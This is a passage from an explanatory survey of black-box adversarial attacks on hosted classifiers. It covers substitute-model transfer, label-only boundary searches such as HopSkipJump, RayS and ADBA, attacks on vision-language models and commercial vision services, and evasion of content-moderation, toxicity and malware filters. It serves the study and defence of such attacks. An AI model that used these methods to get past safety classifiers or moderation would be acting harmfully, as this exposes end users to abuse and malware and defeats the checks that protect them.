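| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, refined | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

At 2016 prices, 800 queries cost about eight cents at Amazon and 40 cents at Google. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, which probably explains why the logistic regression substitute did so well with so few queries. The results are little help in guessing Google's type of model, because which substitute did better depended on the number of queries.

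A faithful copy would have required far more labels. Tramèr and colleagues needed 65,000 to copy a logistic regression that classified digits of only 64 pixels. The logistic regression substitutes here were much less faithful. In a local test against another logistic regression, the basic version of the attack produced a substitute that matched the target on only 72% of digits, even after nine rounds. Training on labels in this way therefore works well for finding inputs that a model misclassifies, even though it copies the model poorly.

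### Traffic signs

Digits are an easy case, so the researchers also trained a network on their own machine to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign in small colour photographs. They started two substitutes with 1,000 images and one with 500. At ε = 0.3, almost all the altered signs fooled the substitutes, and between 64.24% and 69.03% fooled the target. The substitute that started with 500 images was 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42% for the other two, but its altered signs fooled the target about as often or more often.

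The attack needed many more labels than before. Six rounds of doubling turn 500 images into 32,000 and 1,000 images into 64,000, while the target was trained on 35,000. At Google's minimum price, 64,000 labels would still have cost only $32, but that many queries would be easier to notice.

The perturbation bound is also on a different scale here, because Papernot and colleagues divided the pixel values by their standard deviation before training. An ε of 0.3 is therefore three tenths of a standard deviation. A standard deviation can be at most half the range of the values, so no pixel could change by more than 15% of the brightness range, half the limit for digits. The researchers describe the changes to the signs as hard for people to see.

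### Do similar models have similar gradients?

The researchers suggested that adversarial examples transfer because the substitute and the target respond to the same pixels in the same direction, so the fast gradient sign method produces nearly the same change for both. They tested this by comparing the signs of the two models' gradients, pixel by pixel, over the MNIST test set.

For a given pixel, let p be the share of images where the substitute's sign is positive, q the same share for the target, and r the share where both are positive. If the signs were independent, r would equal pq. A chi-square test adds up the departures from this over all pixels, with N images:

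χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

χ² was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the different substitutes, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The gradients are clearly related, but χ² is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work. Examples from the substitute with the lowest χ², which had the same architecture as the target, fooled the target most often, at a rate of 75.74% for ε = 0.4, compared with 61.17% for the substitute with the highest χ².

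The share of images on which the two signs agree is more informative. For random patterns, this share was close to half everywhere in the image. For a real substitute, it was higher near the centre, where the digit is, and rose during training. Substitutes whose examples transferred less well also agreed with the target on fewer pixels. This fits the invented example above, in which a small majority of correct signs was enough.

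In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested how alike two models have to be for examples made for one to fool the other. They trained five models of each type on non-overlapping sets of 10,000 digit images. With ε = 0.3, more than 94% of the examples made for one logistic regression model fooled another. For deep networks, the rate was at least 49%. The shared-gradient explanation works best for logistic regression, because its training has a single best answer, so two models trained on similar data end up with similar weights.

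Adversarial examples can also transfer between different types of model. A support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, mislabelled 91.43% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression. This is not very surprising, since both are linear classifiers, but a decision tree, which has no gradient, also mislabelled 87.42% of them. Combining models helped only partly, as five different models that voted on each label still got up to 44.14% of the examples wrong.

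Deep networks were the hardest to fool in these tests, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on where the examples came from. This range somewhat exaggerates the effect of the source model, because the method for crafting examples on a decision tree changed the images much less than the other methods did. Even the top rate is far below the 84.24% at MetaMind, probably in part because the perturbation bound was 0.25 in these tests and 0.3 in the MetaMind attack. In Papernot and colleagues' local tests, examples from a substitute trained on the target's labels fooled a deep network 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

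### Vulnerable targets and smooth substitutes

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated the effect of the target from that of the substitute. For a small change of ℓ2 length ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss (its error on that input) rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length ‖∇ℓ‖ measures how sensitive the target is to any well-aimed change, whoever is attacking it. The cosine measures how well the substitute aims. It equals 1 when the attacker knows the target exactly and 0 when the gradients are at right angles.

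In the same paper, Demontis and colleagues identify one more influence, the stability of the substitute. If training on a different sample of the same data would greatly change the substitute's loss, an example that fools one version of it may depend on quirks that the target lacks. They therefore predicted that strongly regularised substitutes, whose training penalises large parameters, would work better than ones that fit their data very closely.

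They tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with ℓ2 bounds on the changes of up to 5, compared with up to 8.4 in the MetaMind attack. The strongly regularised substitutes did transfer better on average, although their examples needed larger and more visible changes. The angle between the two models' gradients predicted how similar the attacks on them would be. Results on Android malware were much the same.

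The attackers in these tests made no queries. They trained each substitute on 5,900 correctly labelled digits, separate from the target's training data. Using only a fifth of those digits made little difference. An attacker who can collect similar labelled data may therefore not need the hosted classifier's labels, and the provider would see no sign of the attack until the adversarial examples arrived.

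The advantage of smoother substitutes may also explain why logistic regression beat the deep substitutes at both Amazon and Google with 800 queries, though the deep substitutes did better at both with 6,400. Demontis and colleagues also compared only substitutes of the same type with each other, so their result does not mean that a simple type of model is always the better choice.

The researchers' inspection of random forests, which are collections of decision trees, helps explain the puzzling result for trees. One tree separated 8s from 9s by testing whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which nobody would notice, and the label changed. Any change spread over the whole image is likely to cross some threshold like this, whichever model was used to compute it. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where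 the attack altered at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features and missed most of the trees' tests.

### Photographs and orthogonal gradients

Transfer between large image classifiers is harder to explain in this way. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Examples made for one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Yet the networks' gradients were at right angles to each other, so cos θ should be about zero and the formula predicts almost no transfer.

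The formula may fail here because it holds only for small changes or for models that are close to linear. The root-mean-square change in these photographs was about 23 brightness levels out of 255. When Liu and colleagues kept it below 2, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well. They also found that the networks' decision boundaries line up, even though their gradients do not. A large change could therefore cross the boundaries of two networks even if their gradients at the original image have little in common.

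Similar architecture also did not reliably predict how often examples made for one network would fool another. Three of the five networks were versions of ResNet that differed mainly in depth. Examples made for VGG-16, an unrelated design, fooled the smallest ResNet slightly more often than examples made for the two larger ResNets did. With 100 photographs the difference is tiny, but a strong effect of architecture would have shown up.

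### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models make similar mistakes because they learn the same real patterns in the data, some of which are too faint for people to notice.

In their terms, a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct class, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the perturbation bound allows:

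average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

The shape of an animal's ears may be both useful and robust, while a faint texture may be useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it without visibly altering the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns both kinds of feature.

The main experiment tested whether the faint patterns are real. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new network on these images, which all seem mislabelled to a person, and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

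| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the most convincing because every dog there might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned the visible shapes would get the test images wrong. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the new class.

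If different models learn the same faint patterns, a change that reverses those patterns should fool all of the models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered for one particular network. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples. Five architectures are not many, and some other trait could make a network both quick to learn and easy to fool. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and networks could not learn to classify from them, as the theory predicts. But the existence of such examples also means that some adversarial examples have a different cause.

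*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) further complicates the theory. It compares examples crafted on ordinary classifiers with examples crafted on classifiers trained to resist attack, which should rely less on the faint patterns. The examples from the resistant classifiers transferred better, but they would have transferred poorly if those patterns were the whole reason for transfer. The paper's explanation is that different models share more of their robust features than their non-robust ones.

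The hand-drawn digits in the MetaMind attack also fit poorly with the theory that models share faint patterns because they learn from similar data. The substitute cannot have learned much about MNIST from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad, so it must have learned to imitate MetaMind's classifier mostly from the labels. A change of 0.3 per pixel is also large enough to damage features that people can see, so the result can be explained without invisible patterns. The theory is more relevant to photographs, where much smaller changes can fool a classifier.

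### How far the 2016 results extend

The digits were small, grey and mostly black. Changes as visible as those at ε = 0.3 would not help an attacker whose image has to get past a suspicious person. The drop to 22.35% at ε = 0.25 in the local tests suggests that a stricter limit on the changes would have made the main results much weaker, at least against deep networks.

The choice of substitute also mattered more than the researchers imply in their summary, where they call its effect limited. Across nine architectures, the success rate at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The worst three had no convolutional layers, which detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image. Any attacker would know to include such layers for photographs, but the right choice may be less obvious for financial records.

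The most serious limitation is that the researchers trained all the targets themselves. They knew the classes, the image format and the source of the training data, and they queried the classifier directly rather than through an application. Liu and colleagues raised this point in 2016 and tested Clarifai's ready-made image classifier instead. They did not know its training data or model type, and its labels were very different from ImageNet's. Their examples still transferred, even though they made no queries to train a substitute.

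Some of those examples even produced the specific wrong answer that the researchers had chosen, which is much harder than causing any error. Among the five ImageNet networks, an example designed to get a particular wrong label from one network almost never got that label from another. The researchers solved this by attacking several networks at once. A change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one network's quirks, so it has a better chance of working on a network that the attacker has never seen.

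### Transfer to current vision models

Recent research has moved on to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Attackers can now download a capable one and use it as the substitute, so they no longer need to train one on the target's labels.

In *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), the researchers altered pictures of cats so that Florence-2, a publicly available model, would identify them as dogs. OpenAI's GPT-4V also identified them as dogs, though this test was preliminary and GPT-4V is an older model. The paper's experiments on Florence-2 used an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, or about 0.06, a fifth of the bound used on MNIST digits in 2016.

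Commercial models seem to be harder to fool than downloadable ones. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), ordinary transfer is less effective against them because they differ more from the substitute. For its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, the paper therefore combines several substitutes, as Liu and colleagues did, and varies the image during crafting so that the result does not depend on one exact version of it. With both measures in place, the paper's own technique improved the results on all three models.

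*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites a paper with a much stronger claim in its title, a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. This figure is hard to compare with the 2016 results because the output is text, and the researchers have to decide how wrong a description must be for the attack to count as a success.

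The newest examples come from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which shows how GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to altered images in their normal browser interfaces. All three described a panda as a dog and a pizza as a scene with elephants. Individual replies like these prove that transfer to such models is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

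Some of the errors were also less clear-cut. For an altered picture of a bird, the models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. If a customer used one of these models to sort pictures into "bird" and "tool", it might or might not put that image in the wrong class. Success against a model that writes descriptions is also only indirect evidence about purpose-built classifiers such as Amazon Rekognition.

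## Finding misclassified inputs by label queries alone

An attacker who trains a substitute model has to find suitable images, choose a type of network and hope that the adversarial examples transfer. A boundary search avoids all three problems. The attacker repeatedly alters one image, submits each version to the hosted classifier, and uses the returned labels to find a small change that causes an error. The attacker knows the search has succeeded because the hosted classifier itself has returned the wrong label.

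The drawback of a boundary search is that it must be repeated for every image. Papernot and colleagues collected 6,400 labels once and could then alter any number of digits without further queries. At 20 queries per image, a boundary search uses that many labels after 320 images, and the early searches took far more queries than that per image.

### Measuring the distance to an error

Suppose a classifier F gives an image x its correct label, y. The attacker picks a direction v, which is a fixed pattern of changes to the pixels, and adds more and more of it until the label changes. The amount needed is

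g(v) = min{ r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }

The distance from an input x to the decision boundary in direction v is g(v), which is infinite if the label never changes in that direction. The smallest adversarial change lies in the direction with the smallest g(v), so the attacker needs a way to measure g(v) and to find directions that reduce it.

Bisection, the repeated halving that Lowd and Meek used to copy linear classifiers, measures g(v) from labels alone. Eight queries narrow an interval of length 1 to 1/2⁸ = 1/256. If v shifts every pixel equally, that is about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file, so measuring more finely would be pointless.

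In a two-dimensional example, x is at the origin and the label changes on the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 1:

| Direction | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/0.6 = 1.67 |
| (0, 1) | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1/(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 |

To measure the first distance, the attacker might start with the interval from 1 to 2. The label is correct at 1.5, wrong at 1.75 and correct at 1.625. After eight queries, the attacker has an interval 0.004 wide that contains 1.67.

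The attacker can work out which way to turn by comparing distances. Tilting (1, 0) by about six degrees towards (0, 1) reduces the distance to 1.48, while the same tilt the other way raises it to 1.93. An attacker who keeps every tilt that shortens the distance will end up at the direction (0.6, 0.8), without needing to know those numbers. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary and leads to the nearest error.

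The nearest error depends on the perturbation bound. Under an ℓ∞ bound, only the larger of the two coordinate changes counts, and the best direction is (1, 1), where the label changes once both coordinates have moved by 1/1.4 = 0.71. Along (0.6, 0.8), the second coordinate would have to move by 0.8 to change the label.

Real boundaries are curved, so a straight line may cross one several times, and bisection may not find the closest crossing. Bisection also goes wrong if the service sometimes gives different answers to the same query. *PopSkipJump* (2021) addresses this problem by adapting an earlier boundary search to classifiers whose answers vary randomly.

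### From scores to labels

Early attacks that did not use a substitute model needed the classifier's scores, so they do not work on a service that returns only labels. In 2017, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues estimated a classifier's gradient by changing one pixel at a time and comparing the scores. A full estimate for a colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, so they updated the image a few pixels at a time. In 2018, Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues needed fewer queries because they changed groups of pixels together, and they fooled a content-moderation classifier hosted by Clarifai.

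In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge presented the Boundary Attack, which does not need scores. It reverses the usual order by starting with an image that already has a wrong label and is very different from the original. It then moves the image towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who starts at (1.67, 0) would move along the line towards (0.6, 0.8). They tried the attack on two of Clarifai's models. It is simple and needs no training data, but it wastes queries because a rejected step does not help it choose the next one.

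Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, asked how much harder an attack becomes as the service reveals less. Their basic method estimates the gradient from scores by adding random noise patterns δᵢ to the image and averaging them, with each pattern weighted by the score it produces:

gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σ δᵢ · P(y | x + σδᵢ)

Here n is the number of patterns, σ is the strength of the noise, and P is the score for the class the attacker wants. Patterns that raise the score get more weight in the average, so the average points in a direction that raises it.

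When the service returns only the top label, Ilyas and colleagues estimate a score from how stable the label is under noise. They add faint noise to the image many times and count how often the service returns the label they want. If 35 of 50 noisy copies get the label "dog", the image's score for "dog" is 0.7. The attack starts from a real photograph of a dog and gradually blends in the image to be misclassified. Starting from a dog ensures that some copies get the label "dog" from the beginning.

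They tested the methods on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05:

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

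Hiding the scores did not stop the attack, but it multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. The number rose because the attack uses 50 queries to compute each stand-in for a score and 50 stand-ins to estimate each gradient, for a total of 2,500 queries per step.

The same paper includes a well-known demonstration on Google Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made image classifier. The attack began with a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looks like a group of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The attack used the scores that Google returned, so it was not label-only. It also allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel, twice as much as in the main tests. The demonstration shows that an attacker could force a chosen label on a large commercial classifier, but the paper includes only one image, so it does not show how often this would work.

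### Learning more from each label

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) made better use of labels by collecting them at the decision boundary, where a tiny step can change the answer. The attack bisects to reach the boundary, estimates the direction perpendicular to it, takes a step in that direction, and repeats.

Suppose bisection has reached (1.67, 0) in the example. The attacker queries four points, each a short step away: right, up, left and down. The label is wrong at the first two points and correct at the other two. Adding the first two steps and subtracting the other two gives a direction halfway between right and up, (0.71, 0.71), which is close to the true perpendicular, (0.6, 0.8). If the attacker moves 1.67 in this direction and bisects back towards the origin, the distance from the origin falls from 1.67 to 1.16 in one round.

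Four queries are enough in two dimensions, but an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 components. Even if the boundary were flat, 100 random steps would give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is only about 0.02, where 1 means a perfect match. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) similarly objects that such methods use queries to examine the area around the current point while it is still far from the original image, when it would be better to move.

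Sign-OPT, which Minhao Cheng and colleagues published in 2020, works with g(v) directly. Their earlier method measured how much g changes when v changes slightly, and each measurement needed a new bisection. Sign-OPT checks only whether g rises or falls, which can take a single query. In the example, the attacker knows that the boundary is 1.67 away in direction (1, 0). To test a tilt towards (0, 1), the attacker queries the point 1.67 away in the tilted direction. The label there is wrong, so the boundary is closer in that direction. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random tilts, adds up those that reduce g, subtracts the others, and moves v in the direction of the result.

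RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu (2020), searches for misclassified inputs without estimating the gradient. It is designed for ℓ∞ bounds, where the best change usually moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so the attacker only needs to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken. RayS starts by brightening them all. It then reverses the change in one half of the image, then the other, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping a reversal whenever it reduces the distance to the boundary.

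In an invented four-pixel image, the label changes when 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4c − 0.2d exceeds 0.1, where a to d are the changes to the pixels. Brightening all four by r gives a sum of 0.2r, so the label changes at r = 0.5. Reversing the change to the first two pixels gives −1.4r, so the label never changes. Reversing the last two instead gives 1.4r, and the label changes at about r = 0.07. These two reversals are enough to find the best of the 16 possible sign patterns. Gradients in photographs are less neatly arranged, but neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign, so working with whole blocks saves queries.

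RayS still uses many queries on bisection. ADBA, a 2025 method, compares two patterns at the same distance and reduces that distance until only one of them still causes an error. That pattern is better, and the attacker does not need to find either one's exact distance to the boundary.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, connect these searches to gradient-based attacks. They prove that, under certain conditions, RayS finds a pattern that approaches the one the fast gradient sign method would compute from the model's parameters. Attackers can also approximate that pattern with a substitute model, whereas RayS builds its approximation from labels.

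Other researchers have kept improving the older approaches. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, combine the current direction with the perpendicular to the boundary and use bisection to set the weight of each. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, use the directions of earlier steps to guide the next one, and report needing fewer queries than 13 other methods. One version of their attack also uses information from a substitute model, so the two families of attack now overlap.

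### A better starting direction

The attack by Liu and colleagues saves most of its queries by starting closer to a misclassified input. It divides the photograph into small blocks and breaks each block into wave patterns, much as the JPEG format does. It then generates random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the photograph, and brightens or darkens each pixel according to the sign of the noise there. Generating this starting point requires no queries and no knowledge of the model.

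For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, such a pattern changed the label at an average shift of 0.078 per pixel, compared with 0.363 for random noise. The bound in the main tests was 0.05, so little further search was often needed. One version of the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 20.5% of the images within five queries.

The rest of the search works like ADBA, except that it reverses groups of neighbouring pixels that the starting pattern moves in the same direction. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 groups to consider, depending on block size, instead of about 150,000 separate values.

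Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, counting any wrong label as a success. These are the success rates against ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05:

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| New attack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The lead over ADBA at 100 queries is too large to be chance, because with 200 images each percentage has a margin of error of up to seven points. The lead nearly disappears by 1,000 queries, so the new attack matters most when queries are limited.

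HopSkipJump's results change suspiciously little as the query budget grows, and they probably understate its performance at large budgets. The number of random steps it takes per estimate was tuned to make it competitive with few queries, and a setting that suits 100 queries may be a poor choice for 5,000.

The paper's average query counts can also mislead, because they include only successful attacks. With a limit of 100 queries, HopSkipJump averaged 40 and ADBA averaged 56, although ADBA succeeded more than three times as often. HopSkipJump's average is lower because it fooled the classifier only on the easiest images. If every failed attack used all 100 queries, the averages would be 91 for HopSkipJump, 78 for ADBA and 54 for the new attack.

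ResNet-50 is also one of the easier targets. Within 50 queries, the new attack fooled it on 55.0% of images, but fooled each of three newer designs, ConvNeXt, Swin V2 and DeiT, on only 18.5%. The attack was also much less successful against networks trained to resist attack. Under an ℓ2 bound of 5, its success rate against ResNet-50 after 100 queries was 18.0%. That bound is far stricter than the one in the table, since a shift of 0.05 in all 150,528 components has an ℓ2 length of 19.4.

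The theory behind the new search is less convincing than the measurements. The proof assumes that the true gradient has the same sign across blocks of neighbouring pixels. But among the largest 2% of gradient entries, which matter most, the researchers found that the sign changed after only one or two pixels. The proof still holds for blocks that small, but it then gives little explanation of why grouping pixels should help.

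### Results on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four ready-made image-labelling services. They used ADBA for comparison and left out the other methods to save money. At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, the results were:

| Service | ADBA, success rate | New attack, success rate | New attack, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 19 |
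| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 20 |

When the researchers doubled the bound to 0.1, the new attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on every service. If these figures are reliable, returning only labels gives a ready-made classifier very little protection. The attack in the 2018 label-only test needed millions of queries, but it had to make the classifier return a chosen class.

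The paper does not report how many images the researchers sent to each service. Its general description of the experiments mentions 200, but a sample of that size would produce many percentages ending in .5, as it does in the other tables, and all 24 success rates for the services are whole numbers. These rates would fit a test on 100 images. Even if the researchers rounded the figures, a rate of 99%, which appears twice, requires at least 67 images. The samples were therefore probably large enough to rule out chance, although with 100 images and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

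What counted as an error is less clear, because these services return several labels for one picture, from lists that differ from ImageNet's classes, and the paper gives no rule for comparing them. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an earlier attack on Google Cloud Vision, counted a success whenever the first label in the list changed. By that rule, an attack succeeds if "skiing" drops to second place behind "ski", although both labels are right. The picture of skiers that Google labelled "dog" in 2018 also kept correct labels such as "snow" and "winter" further down the list. Some of these errors might not affect a customer's application that looks for one particular label anywhere in the list.

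A loose rule could also make the services look more fragile than they are. At the larger bound, one version of the new attack needed a median of only four queries on Imagga, too few for much of a search. Either the starting pattern is very effective, or the first label on that service changes easily. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by reporting how often ordinary noise of the same strength changed the label.

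The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than the absolute rates, as long as both were tested on the same images under the same rule. ADBA's 53% on Google suggests that changing the label there was not trivial. The high success rate on Google also has a precedent in the 2022 attack, which fooled the service on 91% of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, at a slightly stricter bound of 12 brightness levels out of 255. But that attack relied on 20 substitute models and was tested only on images that Google had originally labelled correctly.

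No independent team seems to have published a replication of the commercial results by early October 2026. The researchers have released their code and data, so others can repeat the ImageNet tests fairly easily. The services are harder to check because their owners can replace a model at any time without changing the product's name. The paper also gives no query limit for these tests, so the average of about 20 leaves out an unknown number of queries used on the quarter of Tencent images that the attack failed to alter.

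### Forcing a particular wrong label

An attacker who will accept any error only has to move the input to the nearest point outside the correct class's region. With 1,000 classes, any of the 999 wrong labels will do. An attacker who needs the label "dog" has to reach the region for dogs, which may be small and far away. For a logistic regression, the first attacker has to cover the smallest of 999 distances, while the second has to cover one particular distance among them.

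Labels also provide less guidance in a targeted attack. Near the original image, every query is likely to return either the correct class or some unwanted third class, and neither helps the attacker find images classified as dogs. The search therefore usually starts from a photograph of a dog, which is far from the original, and works back towards it. The noise that gives Liu and colleagues their head start is of little help here because it reproduces how strong the coarse and fine patterns are but not where they line up to form shapes. They suggest that a targeted version would have to take this information from a picture of the target class.

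Substitute models are also less reliable when the attacker wants a particular label. Ilyas and colleagues report that in the 2016 test on Clarifai, only 18% of the examples designed to produce a particular label transferred. A boundary search is more dependable if the attacker can make enough queries, because it continues until the model returns the chosen label.

Researchers still treat targeted attacks as a separate problem. The 2025 attack mentioned above for its criticism of gradient estimates uses the edges in an image to get close to the original quickly, then deals with the finer geometry of the boundary later. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) looks for better search directions in targeted label-only attacks. The success rates of 75% to 100% on commercial services do not apply to an attacker who needs one specific answer.

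### Text, tables and programs

All of these searches assume that an input stays valid after any small change by the attacker. This is nearly true of photographs, since a slightly brighter pixel is still valid, but not of most other kinds of data that customers send to a classifier.

Bisection doesn't work on text because there is no midpoint between words such as "excellent" and "awful". According to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), most label-only attacks on text try substitutes for the word at one position, then move on to another. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a 20-word review with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. An attacker who picks the best word at one position may also miss two changes that work only together. Distance in pixel values doesn't apply to text, so researchers limit the number of changed words or the change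 in meaning. They also have to make sure that a person would still give the text its original label, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a review changes the opinion it expresses.

Tables mix several kinds of fields. Bisection works well on a single number, such as the amount of a loan, and can find the exact amount at which a bank's classifier switches from "approve" to "reject". It does not work on categories such as "renter" and "homeowner", which have no midpoint. Some fields also depend on others. If an applicant changes the monthly income, the annual income and the ratio of debt to income must change with it, or a simple consistency check will reject the application. An applicant who gets approved by actually asking for a smaller loan has not evaded the classifier, because the loan itself has changed.

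Programs and documents are the most fragile inputs, because changing a single byte can stop a file from working. A classifier often receives only a list of features computed from the file, such as which functions a program calls. A boundary search might find a nearby list labeled "harmless", but there may be no working program with those features. Weilin Xu and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by changing the files themselves. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, the attack started with a malicious PDF and used a genetic algorithm, which produces many random variants, keeps the most promising ones and varies them again. The final document had to be labeled "benign" and still behave maliciously. Each variant therefore needs one test for its label and another for whether it still works. The second test runs on the attacker's own machine, where the provider cannot see it.

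## From a wrong label to harm for customers and end users

A wrong label causes harm only if a person or an application acts on it. An attacker who has used a test account to find an altered photograph that the classifier mislabels must still get it into the victim's application. The alteration must still produce the wrong label after any compression or printing. Other filters and human reviewers must miss the error, and the application must then do something harmful because of the label.

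The chance that one attempt causes harm is the product of the chances at each step, measured among the attempts that passed the steps before it:

P(harm) = P(submitted) × P(survives) × P(missed by other checks) × P(acted on)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.18. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have an 86% chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a check that stops the first altered picture will probably stop a similar one, and the application may close the account. The number of attempts an attacker gets can therefore matter as much as the classifier's error rate.

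Whether an alteration survives depends on what kind it is. In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues found that ordinary random noise could make Google's Cloud Vision return wrong labels. When they ran the noisy pictures through a noise filter first, the service mostly returned the original labels. Larger, coarser changes survive better. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier mislabelled it in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They had designed the stickers for a classifier whose parameters they knew, and that classifier did not control the car.

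### Content moderation

If a website's classifier passes a harmful picture or comment, the end users who see it suffer first. The customer who runs the site has to handle complaints and may lose advertisers, while the provider risks little more than its reputation. Anyone can post such content, and many sites publish posts automatically.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective service, which scores comments for toxicity. They altered abusive comments so that the scores fell sharply, though readers could still understand the insults. Something similar happens in practice. One respondent to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of 139 machine-learning practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then share what they learned.

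Large sites rely on more than one classifier. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe Facebook's spam detection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They know the system well because one of them works for Facebook's parent company, Meta. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attacks that rely on many queries, and few posts reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so a spammer may not know which layer flagged a post or what triggered it. A boundary search needs a quick and consistent label for every small change, so it would be very hard to run under these conditions.

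A site can also harm honest users by defending itself. Suppose it receives a million posts, of which 1% are abusive, and lowers its blocking threshold after an attack. If it then blocks 2% of harmless posts instead of 1%, honest users lose another 9,900 posts.

### Malware and phishing

A malware detector's mistakes lead to harm more directly than a content filter's. If the detector labels a malicious file harmless, the file may run on an employee's computer within seconds, and the company that bought the detector suffers most of the harm.

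An error in a classifier that runs before the malware detector can also let malware through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Gmail, where a small classifier identifies each attachment's type and sends it to a suitable scanner. If the classifier gets the type wrong, the wrong scanner examines the file. Google had published the classifier, so the researchers could study it on their own machines. They fooled it about 90% of the time and got malware through Gmail. Google has since deployed a defence they helped to develop.

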